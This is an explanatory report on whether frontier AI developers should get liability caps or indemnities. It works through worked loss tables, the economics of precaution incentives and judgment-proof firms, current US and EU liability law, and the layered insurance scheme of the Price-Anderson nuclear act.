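# Liability Caps and Indemnities for Catastrophic AI Risk

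## What liability caps and indemnities are

A liability cap is a limit on what a company must pay for harm it causes. An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay losses or claims that would otherwise fall on another. Governments use both, often together, in industries where a single accident could cost more than the responsible company owns. In the United States, these include nuclear power, passenger rail, aviation and space launch. Both change who bears a loss without reducing it. Under a cap, the people harmed bear any loss above the limit unless someone else has agreed to pay it.

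Legislators, researchers and AI companies are debating whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should get similar treatment, perhaps in exchange for meeting safety conditions. The value of a cap to a developer, and its cost to everyone else, depend on how much the developer would owe without one.

Tort law lets people sue for harm even when they have no contract with whoever caused it. The usual claim is negligence, which requires the claimant to prove that the company owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their damage. A company that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, but it can still be liable under strict liability. In a strict liability claim over a product, the claimant has to prove only a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, according to The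 Legal 500's guide for software businesses, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

Companies that face such claims buy insurance. An insurer collects premiums from many customers, holds reserves, and pays the few who have a loss in a given year. The customer usually pays the first part of any loss, called the retention, and the policy covers the rest up to a stated limit. Insurers in turn buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, so that one terrible year does not ruin them. This works when losses are mostly independent, as with house fires, which rarely destroy a thousand homes in different towns in the same week. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, warns that AI may break this condition, because a fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of unrelated policyholders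 together. Spreading such a correlated loss among reinsurers helps much less. For some catastrophic risks, such as nuclear accidents, the state pays for losses above the private limits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes this role as reinsurer of last resort; a more common name is a government backstop.

Caps are set by legislation or by contract, and the difference matters most to bystanders. A statutory cap limits what one defendant, or all defendants together, must pay for one event. It binds everyone with a claim under that law, whether or not they agreed to it. A contractual cap is a limit that two parties agree between themselves. Suppose a software supplier's contract limits its liability to $1 million. If the software fails and costs the customer $50 million, the customer recovers only $1 million. A passer-by injured by the same failure can still sue the supplier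 for the full amount, because they never signed the contract.

Indemnities also come in two forms. In a one-way indemnity, one party promises to cover another's losses or legal bills and gets no such promise in return. The victim can still sue the protected party, but the party that gave the indemnity funds the payment. In a reciprocal indemnity, also known as knock-for-knock, each party pays for harm to its own people and property, regardless of who was at fault. Offshore oil companies and their drilling contractors commonly sign such terms. If the contractor's mistake destroys $30 million of the oil company's equipment and $10 million of its own, each company bears its own loss, and neither has to litigate over blame. A third party hurt in the accident is not bound by the agreement and may sue either company. Both forms of indemnity protect a party only to the extent that the party that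 gave the indemnity can pay.

### One $10 billion accident under four arrangements

Suppose a firm causes an accident that does $10 billion of damage, for which it is fully liable. Its assets and insurance total $2 billion. For simplicity, suppose also that there are no legal costs and that the victims do not have to compete with the firm's lenders, although in a real bankruptcy they often would.

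| Arrangement | Firm pays | Government pays | Fund pays | Victims left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $2 billion | 0 | 0 | $8 billion |
| $1 billion statutory cap | $1 billion | 0 | 0 | $9 billion |
| Government indemnity from the first dollar | 0 | $10 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $1 billion cap and a $5 billion compensation fund | $1 billion | 0 | $5 billion | $4 billion |

Under full liability, the victims are entitled to $10 billion but recover only $2 billion, because the firm is judgment-proof: it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, and so has less reason to fear them. The remaining $8 billion falls on the victims, their health and property insurers, and taxpayers if a legislature later approves public relief.

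The cap forgives $9 billion of the firm's liability, but the firm could not have paid $8 billion of that anyway. The victims therefore lose only $1 billion because of the cap, and the firm survives with that $1 billion. The victims' loss depends on the firm's wealth. If the same firm could pay $50 billion, full liability would compensate everyone and the cap would cost the victims $9 billion. If it could pay only $500 million, the cap would change nothing.

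A government indemnity compensates victims in full at taxpayers' expense. The table shows the version most generous to the firm. With a retention of $1 billion, the firm would pay that much first and the government would pay $9 billion. With a retention of $2 billion, the firm would pay all $2 billion it had and the government would pay $8 billion. If the retention were $3 billion, the government would owe $7 billion, but the firm would be $1 billion short of its share. Victims would bear that shortfall unless the indemnity also covered the firm's insolvency. The government could also limit how much it promised to pay, which would leave victims with some of the loss.

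The effect of a cap with a fund depends on how much money the fund holds and who put it there. The money might come from levies on the industry before any accident, from retrospective premiums that every member of the industry owes after one, or from the public. With $5 billion in the fund, the victims collect $6 billion, three times what they get under full liability. Let *L* be the loss, *W* what the firm can pay, *C* the cap and *F* the fund. Under full liability, victims receive the smaller of *L* and *W*. Under the capped arrangement, they receive the smallest of *L*, *W* and *C*, plus up to *F* towards whatever remains unpaid. So when the cap is below the firm's means and the loss is above them, victims receive more under the capped arrangement if *F* is larger than *W* − *C*. In this example, that requires a fund of just over $1 billion. For the firm with $50 billion, the fund would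 need $9 billion to match full liability.

A contractual cap or a reciprocal indemnity between the firm and its suppliers divides losses among the business partners themselves, so it would not appear in the table. Such terms affect people outside the contract only indirectly, by changing which company still has money when the claims come in.

### Who pays for AI harm by default

AI developers in the United States currently fall in the first row. Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so people harmed by an AI system must rely on general tort law, which is mostly state law. It is largely unsettled when that law makes a model's developer liable. A court might have to decide whether a model is a product or a service, whether its developer owed any duty to a stranger, and whether a criminal's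 misuse of the model breaks the chain of causation. Tran observes that when one company builds an application on another's model, the upstream company's responsibility can remain legally unsettled even where the case against the company that deployed the application is fairly clear.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (Reason, October 2025) pointed to two early lawsuits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, as possible tests of whether AI companies owe a duty of care. Both involve teenagers who killed themselves after forming intimate attachments to chatbots. Someone killed in an attack that a stranger planned with a model's help is much less directly connected to the developer than these users of a consumer product were, so a ruling for the families would not settle whether the developer is liable for that death.

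The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make AI systems products under federal law. A summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. The bill would also void user terms that unreasonably restrict liability. Companies that deploy a model could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, which would shift the first payment towards the developer. State legislators who write transparency rules for frontier models have sometimes avoided creating new liability. Amendments to Illinois's SB 315, for example, clarify that it creates no civil liability, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

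The EU has gone further by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes software among the products for which manufacturers are strictly liable. The Legal 500 notes that this covers cloud services. The directive also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, which plausibly covers a developer whose model is built into someone else's application. If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, but the unproven point is likely, the court must presume it, and the company may try to rebut the presumption.

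Article 15 of the directive forbids any limit on this liability towards the injured person, whether by contract or by national law. A member state therefore could not cap AI developers' liability for product claims on its own; the EU would have to amend the directive. When the liable company is insolvent, Article 8 allows member states to compensate victims through existing or new schemes, preferably without public revenue. In the $10 billion example, the company would be liable for the full amount but pay only $2 billion, a compensation fund would pay $5 billion, and the victims would go uncompensated for the remaining $3 billion.

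That is too optimistic for many AI catastrophes, because the directive covers only some kinds of loss. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss of non-professional data. A cyberattack that shut down factories and banks for a week might cause $10 billion of damage, very little of which the directive would cover. A developer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, because their developers often do not know what the models can do, although member states may restrict or remove it.

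The new regime covers only products that first reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. A directive needs national legislation to take full effect, and *Same Rules; Different Routes*, an Eversheds Sutherland article dated 3 November 2026, lists only Hungary and Croatia as having completed that legislation. Another 12 states had started, and the remaining 13 had reported no significant progress.

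The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to strengthen claimants' procedural position in fault-based cases. In February 2025 it announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally decided to do so on 16 July 2025 (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). That December the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). In a plenary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, while the centre-right said the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).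 As far as public reporting shows, no new proposal had followed by mid-November, and each country's own law still governs fault-based claims over AI.

### Legal thresholds for a catastrophe

The $1 billion figure that recurs in American AI legislation is part of the definition of a catastrophe, not a cap on liability. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise from the model's expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from the model's escape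 from control. A model that wrecked a power grid by mistake might therefore cause $10 billion of damage and still fall outside the definition.

The California threshold creates duties for developers but does not change the damages they owe to victims under tort law. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If catastrophic harm occurs, the developer must report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

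Anthropic's draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, uses the California figures for a different purpose. According to Politico reporting carried by CNA, the government could block a model only if it foreseeably and imminently threatened to kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) stresses that the bill is an early, private draft, and adds that the incidents leading laboratories recently disclosed did not cause widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. In the policy framework behind the bill, Anthropic (2026) wrote that complying with a federal regime should not in itself make a developer immune from state-law claims.

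In Illinois's SB 3444, the threshold does affect liability. The bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would shield developers that had met certain conditions from liability for critical harms. It defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, again through a weapon of mass destruction or autonomous criminal conduct. The bill is not law, and the last action BillTrack50 (2026) lists is its return to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026.

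Even SB 3444 is not a cap, and in one respect it has the opposite effect. If a model caused $990 million of qualifying property damage and injured nobody, the bill would not apply, and the developer could be liable for the whole sum under ordinary tort law. If the damage reached $1 billion, a developer that met the bill's conditions would owe nothing. Under a $1 billion cap, the same developer could owe the full amount in either case.

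## How a cap changes the incentive to take care

A cap can affect whether an accident happens as well as who pays for it. A firm that can lose at most $1 billion in a $10 billion accident has less reason to spend money on preventing it. How much less depends on what the precautions cost and whether the firm could have paid the full damages.

### The accident model

Economists usually start with a firm that chooses how much to spend on precautions, *x*. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as the firm spends more, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes a loss *L*. Assume that the firm is strictly liable, so it owes damages however careful it was, and risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a certain loss of $1.

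The cost to society is the spending on precautions plus the expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

This total is lowest when the last dollar of precautions reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Write *p*′(*x*) for the change in probability from one more dollar of spending, which is a negative number. Efficient care then satisfies

1 = −*p*′(*x*)*L*

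The firm's own costs are lower, because it cannot lose more than the cap *C* or more than its assets *W*. It minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*L*, *C*, *W*)

and stops spending when 1 = −*p*′(*x*) × min(*L*, *C*, *W*). Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses this model with the loss and the assets; a cap enters the same way, as one more limit. With a $10 billion loss and a $1 billion cap, the firm stops at the point where another dollar of precautions would save it only a dollar. That same dollar would reduce society's expected loss by $10.

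Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion in harm, and its probability is $1 million divided by the firm's spending on precautions. Efficient spending is then $100 million, which leaves a 1% chance of an accident. Under a $2.5 billion cap, the firm spends $50 million and the chance is 2%. The cap saves the firm $50 million in precautions but adds $100 million to the expected loss. Other formulas would give other numbers, but a cap reduces care only when it is smaller than both the harm and the firm's assets, so a $5 billion cap doesn't change the incentives of a firm that owns $3 billion.

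### One precaution under five arrangements

In practice, precautions are often all-or-nothing. Suppose a firm is about to launch a project that could cause a $10 billion accident, and that $20 million of precautions would cut the probability from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so the precautions are worth $50 million to society. The firm's own expected saving is only 0.5% of what it would lose in an accident. It buys the precautions if that saving exceeds $20 million, which requires that it would lose more than $4 billion.

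| Arrangement | Loss that counts for the firm | What the precautions save it | Buys them? | Launches if the project earns it more than | Project's cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, ample assets | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes | $70 million | $70 million |
| $5 billion cap, ample assets | $5 billion | $25 million | Yes | $45 million | $70 million |
| $1 billion cap, ample assets | $1 billion | $5 million | No | $10 million | $100 million |
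| No cap, $3 billion in assets | $3 billion | $15 million | No | $30 million | $100 million |
| No cap, $3 billion in assets, compulsory insurance priced by risk | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes | $70 million | $70 million |

The $5 billion cap halves the firm's liability without changing its decision about these precautions. But it would deter the firm from taking equally effective precautions that cost between $25 million and $50 million. It would also remove the firm's financial incentive to limit damage above $5 billion once an accident had begun. Suppose an emergency shutdown system could reduce the loss from $10 billion to $6 billion. At a 1% chance of an accident, the system is worth $40 million to society, but the firm gains nothing from it because it would pay $5 billion either way.

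The last two columns concern how much of a risky activity firms undertake, which economists distinguish from how carefully they do it. With the precautions, the project costs society $20 million in spending and $50 million in expected loss, or $70 million in total. Under the $1 billion cap, the firm skips the precautions and expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it launches any project that earns more than that. Without the precautions, the project costs society $100 million, so if nobody else benefits, every project that earns between $10 million and $100 million makes society worse off. Under the $5 billion cap, the firm still takes the precautions in this example, but it also launches projects that earn between $45 million and $70 million, which is less than they cost society.

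### Judgment-proof firms

The firm with $3 billion in assets turns down the precautions even though no law caps its liability, because bankruptcy limits its losses. Shavell (1986) proved in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that under strict liability, a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all, and above that point its care increases with its wealth. Such firms also take on too many risky activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm, because it has only $100 million to lose.

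Negligence law reduces the problem because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would treat the $20 million of precautions as reasonable care, buying them removes the firm's whole expected liability instead of half of it. The precautions are then worthwhile for a firm with only $2 billion at stake, so the firm with $3 billion would buy them, but a firm with a $1 billion cap still would not. This matters for AI because most American claims against developers would rest on negligence. But the incentive is this strong only if the developer knows what a court will require, and courts have hardly begun to say what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Negligence law also does not limit the number of risky projects. A careful firm pays none of the remaining $50 million of expected loss, so it would launch a project that earned only slightly more than the $20 million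 it spent on precautions.

Bankruptcy also has an effect in the other direction, making safety slightly cheaper for a firm that an accident would bankrupt, because the firm would lose that money in the accident even if it hadn't spent it on safety. In the example, this is worth about $100,000 to the firm with $3 billion, or 0.5% of the $20 million. Shavell notes that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it matters little for rare catastrophes.

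The evidence that firms behave as the model predicts comes from other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites two studies of environmental liability, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) and Boomhower (2019), as strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. Boomhower also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI developers, because none has yet faced a judgment close to the most it could pay.

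### Insurance and moral hazard

In the last row of the table, the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss, which is $100 million without the precautions and $50 million with them. The firm has to pay only the premium, not $10 billion, so it spends $20 million on precautions to save $50 million on its premium, as a richer firm would.

The firm would not choose to buy this insurance, because the premium and the precautions together cost $70 million. If it goes uninsured and skips the precautions, it has a 1% chance of losing everything it owns, an expected loss of $30 million. Most of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on victims. This is why Shavell finds that a judgment-proof firm has little motive to insure, and why insurance usually has to be compulsory.

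Requiring every firm to have $10 billion in assets would be cruder than requiring insurance. It would exclude a firm with $3 billion even if its project earned $200 million and it could easily pay a $50 million premium. It would also leave the incentives of the firms it admits unchanged, whereas risk-based premiums give them a further reason to be careful.

Insurance helps only if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precautions. Suppose it cannot, and so charges $100 million regardless. The firm then saves nothing by taking them. Before it insured, it would at least have bought equally effective precautions that cost less than $15 million, but now it would buy none. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care to avoid a loss when somebody else will pay for it. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads to efficient care if insurers can observe care, and to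 no care if they cannot.

Insurers can limit moral hazard by inspecting the firm, refusing to cover it until it adopts certain practices, or rejecting a claim when it has broken the policy's terms. They can also require a retention, the part of a loss that the firm pays itself, but that alone would not be enough in this example. The retention would have to exceed $4 billion before the firm bought the precautions, and the firm has only $3 billion.

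For AI, some precautions are much easier to observe than others. An insurer could probably verify that a developer had commissioned an outside test or restricted access to a dangerous capability. It would have more trouble judging whether the developer's own researchers had looked seriously for problems they would rather not find. Shavell makes the same distinction for a nuclear plant, where an insurer can check that a safety device is present more easily than how well the utility trains its operators.

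Government indemnities create moral hazard too. If the government pays from the first dollar and charges nothing, the firm has no financial reason to prevent the accident. A fee helps only if it varies with safety. The US government based its nuclear indemnity fees on a plant's maximum power output (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*), so running the plant more carefully did not reduce them.

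Risk-based premiums can also correct for a developer's underestimate of its own risk, which full liability cannot do. Suppose precautions that cost $20 million would halve a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, but a rich, uncapped developer believes the chance is only 0.1%. It expects the precautions to save $5 million, so it doesn't take them. An insurer with a better estimate would still offer a $50 million discount for taking them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects this kind of error to be common, because the developers that most underestimate the danger are likely to move fastest and win the market. Insurers might be wrong as well, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

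### The economic case for a cap

Trout recommends a cap for AI catastrophes, together with strict liability and compulsory insurance, even though the arguments so far make a cap look like a mistake. He does so largely because he thinks the insurance would be impossible or prohibitively expensive without one.

Insurers want to know the most they could lose. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists six criteria for an insurable risk, including a bounded maximum loss and a premium that both buyer and insurer can accept. A liability cap sets that maximum loss, but so does the limit in an ordinary insurance policy, so insurance can exist without a cap. A cap is more useful if lawmakers want a developer to insure its entire liability, because the developer can do so only if that liability is no larger than the cover available.

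*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a layer of government cover above the private layers gave insurers the confidence to enter the nuclear power market. This supports a backstop, which the government can provide without capping what victims may claim.

The argument about premiums is stronger. Insurers charge extra when they are unsure of the odds. Suppose they charge double the expected loss. The careful firm, whose expected loss is $50 million, would then pay $100 million for full cover, plus $20 million for precautions. It would lose money on a project that earned $110 million, even though the project would be worthwhile for society. With a $5 billion cap and cover to match, the premium would be $50 million and the project could go ahead. But the victims would take on an uninsured expected loss of $25 million. They are no better than insurers at estimating the odds, and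 many are less able to absorb a large loss. The higher premium might also be accurate, because if the chance of an accident really is 1% even with the precautions, the expected loss is $100 million and the project should not go ahead.

Trout also argues that frontier AI could produce large benefits that its developers do not capture. Suppose a model would be worth $200 million to society, but its developer would collect only $60 million of that. Under full liability, the developer faces costs of $70 million and does not launch, so society misses out on a net gain of $130 million. A $5 billion cap lowers the developer's costs to $45 million. The developer then launches and still buys the precautions, so society gets the $130 million. Under a $1 billion cap, the developer launches without the precautions, and the net gain is only $100 million.

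This is a reasonable argument for helping the developer, but a cap is a strange way to do it. A subsidy of slightly more than $10 million would also get the model launched, while keeping full liability and the precautions. Taxpayers would pay for it instead of the people harmed by an accident. A cap is also worth more to a firm when its project is more dangerous. The $1 billion cap relieves a firm of $90 million in expected damages if its model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, but only $9 million for an equally beneficial model with a 0.1% chance.

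### How high a cap would have to be

Trout would set the cap "well above the expected solvency" of the developers (what they could be expected to pay) and require them to insure. In the model, the extra care comes entirely from the insurance. If a firm has $3 billion and no insurance, a $5 billion cap changes nothing. If the firm must also carry risk-priced insurance up to the cap, its decisions reflect $5 billion of loss instead of $3 billion, and it buys the precautions. A cap with mandatory insurance can therefore produce more care than unlimited liability, provided that the cap exceeds what the firm could pay and an insurer will sell the cover.

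Both conditions are hard for the largest developers to meet. In 2025, Trout estimated that a single company could get at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and used valuations of roughly $60 billion for Anthropic, $80 billion for xAI and $300 billion for OpenAI. He thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt many of the start-ups, but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon.

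Anthropic has since gone public. Its November 2026 share sale valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the value at about $2 trillion when trading opened. If these figures measured what Anthropic could pay, a cap well above that amount would have to be in the trillions. The combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, which is the capital behind their policies, was only about $1.1 trillion on Trout's figures.

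Market value is a poor measure of what a company can pay, however. It reflects the profits investors expect, and the company can turn it into cash for victims only by borrowing or selling new shares. Anthropic's share offering and a private placement raised about $107 billion. But the company also has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to Reuters, and it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Head Topics' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026), a repost of an ABC News article. Neither figure suggests that Anthropic has much idle cash, though a net loss is not the same as cash spent. In a bankruptcy, the computing providers could have claims that compete with those of the victims.

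More importantly, the accident itself could destroy much of the company's value. Customers might leave, a regulator might shut down the model, and investors might refuse to provide more money just as the damages fell due. Even without an accident, Anthropic's shares fell from $111.50 to about $99 on the first day of trading, a loss of more than $200 billion on Reuters' valuation. If a catastrophe wiped out 90% of a $1.5 trillion valuation, the company could raise at most $150 billion, even if it could turn all its remaining value into cash. A $200 billion cap would then exceed what the company could pay, so victims could not collect the full amount. Insurance money does not depend on the developer's share price, but $20 billion of it would cover only a tenth of the capped liability.

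The collapse in value does affect incentives, since shareholders lose that money whether or not victims receive any of it. Suppose an accident would cost the firm in the example $5 billion in lost business, on top of damages capped at $1 billion. The firm then has $6 billion at stake and buys the precautions. For a company that depends so heavily on future profits, a cap may therefore weaken care less than in the basic model, though it would reduce victims' compensation just as much. The size of this effect depends on the accident, because customers have less reason to abandon a product that harms strangers than one that harms them.

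Trout, who works for an AI insurer, once treated judgment-proofness as the main reason developers would take too little care. By 2025 he put more weight on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from safety research they did not pay for. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is an intuition rather than evidence. He chose $20 billion because insurers could cover roughly that much, so his guess is a poor guide to how developers would respond to liability for a trillion-dollar accident. If he is right, though, both caps and unlimited liability affect developers' care less than the model implies.

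Trout wrote in 2024 that a cap far above about $200 billion would probably produce little extra care and simply reduce the amount of activity. This would be true if developers ran out of useful precautions to buy. In the example, if the $20 million package is the only one available, raising the cap from $5 billion to $10 billion has no effect on care. But with the smooth formula, quadrupling the amount at stake always doubles spending on precautions, whether it starts at $2.5 billion or $200 billion. Trout doesn't estimate which case is closer to the truth for AI. In a later article, he argues that developers neglect research into catastrophic risks and that the field still has room for basic discoveries, which suggests that more money could still buy more safety, at least over several years.

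Less activity isn't necessarily bad, because society is better off without a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. Care and activity are also hard to separate for frontier AI. A developer with more to lose might delay a model for six months to test it, which would count as reduced activity even though the delay was a form of care.

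## How nuclear power layers insurance beneath a cap

American nuclear plants have combined a statutory cap on liability with compulsory insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. Congress wanted to remove this obstacle and ensure that victims would have some money to claim. The government originally promised most of that money, but today almost all of it would come from insurers and the owners of other reactors.

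### Two layers of private money

Each site with a large reactor must carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms", in the words of the act, as quoted in the Federal Register. A pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers effectively sets the amount, because nobody else sells this cover. When the pool offers more, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, raises its requirement, which is now $500 million. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million for this cover in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Reactors at the same site share the $500 million, which American Nuclear Insurers describes as a lifetime limit, so earlier claims can use up some of it.

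If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to a maximum of about $158 million per reactor. They owe this retrospective premium even if their own plants had nothing to do with the accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing by Congress's research arm, multiplies the maximum premium by the 95 reactors in the scheme and adds the site's insurance:

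95 × $158.026 million + $500 million = $15.5 billion

If a court finds that claims may exceed this sum, the owners can also owe a surcharge of up to 5% on their premiums:

95 × $158.026 million × 1.05 + $500 million = $16.3 billion

The industry's liability for one accident stops there. This cap rises and falls with the number of reactors, unlike a cap set by statute at a fixed amount. Each closure can reduce it by about $158 million, and each new large reactor raises it by as much. The 95 reactors are the 94 in operation and San Onofre 1, a closed reactor in California that still belongs to the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) still counted 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites in August 2026, and reported plans to restart three closed ones. If all three joined the scheme, the cap would rise by nearly $500 million.

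The table shows who would pay for damage from a single reactor. The $90 billion case is based roughly on the Congressional Research Service's figure, which cites media reports, for damage to the public from the Fukushima disaster.

| Damage | Site's insurer pays | All reactor owners pay | Owed per reactor | Left above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $100 million | 0 |
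| $90 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $73.7 billion |

In the $10 billion case, victims would eventually recover everything, but they might have to wait because owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that limit, the whole industry would provide at most $2.3 billion a year. Collecting $9.5 billion would then take more than four years, and collecting the maximum premiums would take more than six. The limit spares owners a sudden bill but hurts victims who need the money quickly. Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court must also approve a plan for which claims to pay first.

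The NRC requires each owner to prove every year that it could pay its premium. Federal regulations, published in the eCFR, let an owner do this with a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or accounts that show enough cash. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a lien on its property, and eventually terminate its operating licence. These safeguards work well if one owner is in trouble, but they might work less well if the accident exposed a flaw in a common reactor design. The NRC might then shut down many plants at once, and their owners would lose revenue just as the premiums came due.

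Fukushima also involved three reactors at one site. The Congressional Research Service treats a similar American disaster as three incidents, each with its own round of premiums, which would raise the cap to $47.8 billion. Every reactor in the scheme would then owe almost $500 million. Even so, about $42 billion of a $90 billion loss would exceed the cap.

### What Congress has promised above the cap

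In 1975, Congress committed itself to doing whatever was necessary to protect the public from a disaster that exceeded the cap. In 1988 it went further and set the goal of "full and prompt compensation" for all public liability claims. Hanson (2021) describes both commitments in *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, a vote by the NRC's chairman that reproduces a draft of the agency's report to Congress. The act also requires the President to send Congress a compensation plan.

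The act does not guarantee that victims will be paid for damage above the cap. It does not specify where the money would come from, and any payment would need a new vote in Congress. Congress could tax the nuclear industry, spend public money, or compensate victims only in part. Owners, however, are protected immediately, since they owe nothing above the cap unless Congress changes the law. The main uncertainty about a very large accident therefore falls on the victims.

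People harmed by a nuclear accident have few other sources of compensation. Property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act is supposed to cover them. A family whose house became uninhabitable could not claim on its home insurance and leave the insurer to recover the money from the utility.

### How victims reach the money

Price-Anderson channels payment to the reactor owner. Victims can sue a company that supplied a faulty valve, but the owner's insurance and the industry's retrospective premiums cover the supplier's liability as well, so victims do not have to work out which of dozens of contractors can afford to pay them. Because the supplier does not pay the damages, it has less to lose from selling a bad valve, although the owner can inspect parts carefully and refuse to buy from careless suppliers.

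The act also removes some obstacles that victims face in an ordinary lawsuit. If the NRC declares a severe release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner must waive most of its legal defenses. It cannot escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care or that someone else caused the accident. Victims must still prove that the release harmed them, which is difficult for cancers that appear decades later and have many other possible causes.

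The waiver applies only to very serious accidents. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, did not qualify. For lesser releases, federal courts disagree about what a claimant has to prove. Most appeals courts that have considered the question apply federal radiation limits, which gives companies that stay within them a safe harbor from liability. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp.*, a case about radioactive material stored in Missouri, and allowed two sisters to rely on state standards of care even if the defendants had complied with federal rules.

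In May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to settle the matter. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) counts three appeals courts on the other side, while Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* counts five. After nearly 70 years of the act, the rules that decide whether anyone owes damages are still much less clear than the cap, and a company's liability for a small release depends on where it happens.

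### How the government withdrew its indemnity

In 1957, a nuclear plant carried $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised another $500 million. The cap was the sum of the two, $560 million. Congress expected the arrangement to last only until utilities had built up a safety record and insurers would sell them enough cover. Insurers offered more over time, but still far too little for a catastrophe.

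Congress found a different source of money in 1975, when it introduced retrospective premiums. Each increase in private money reduced the government's share by the same amount. Sites eventually carried $160 million of insurance, and each reactor owed up to $5 million after an accident. In November 1982, the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, and the arithmetic came out exactly:

$160 million + 80 × $5 million = $560 million

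Once the government's indemnity for large reactors had shrunk to nothing, taxpayers no longer underwrote the first $560 million of damage. Victims were no better off, because the cap had stayed at the same dollar amount through 25 years of inflation. After that, new reactors raised the cap rather than replacing public money. Congress raised the cap much further in 1988 by increasing the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor and tying it to inflation.

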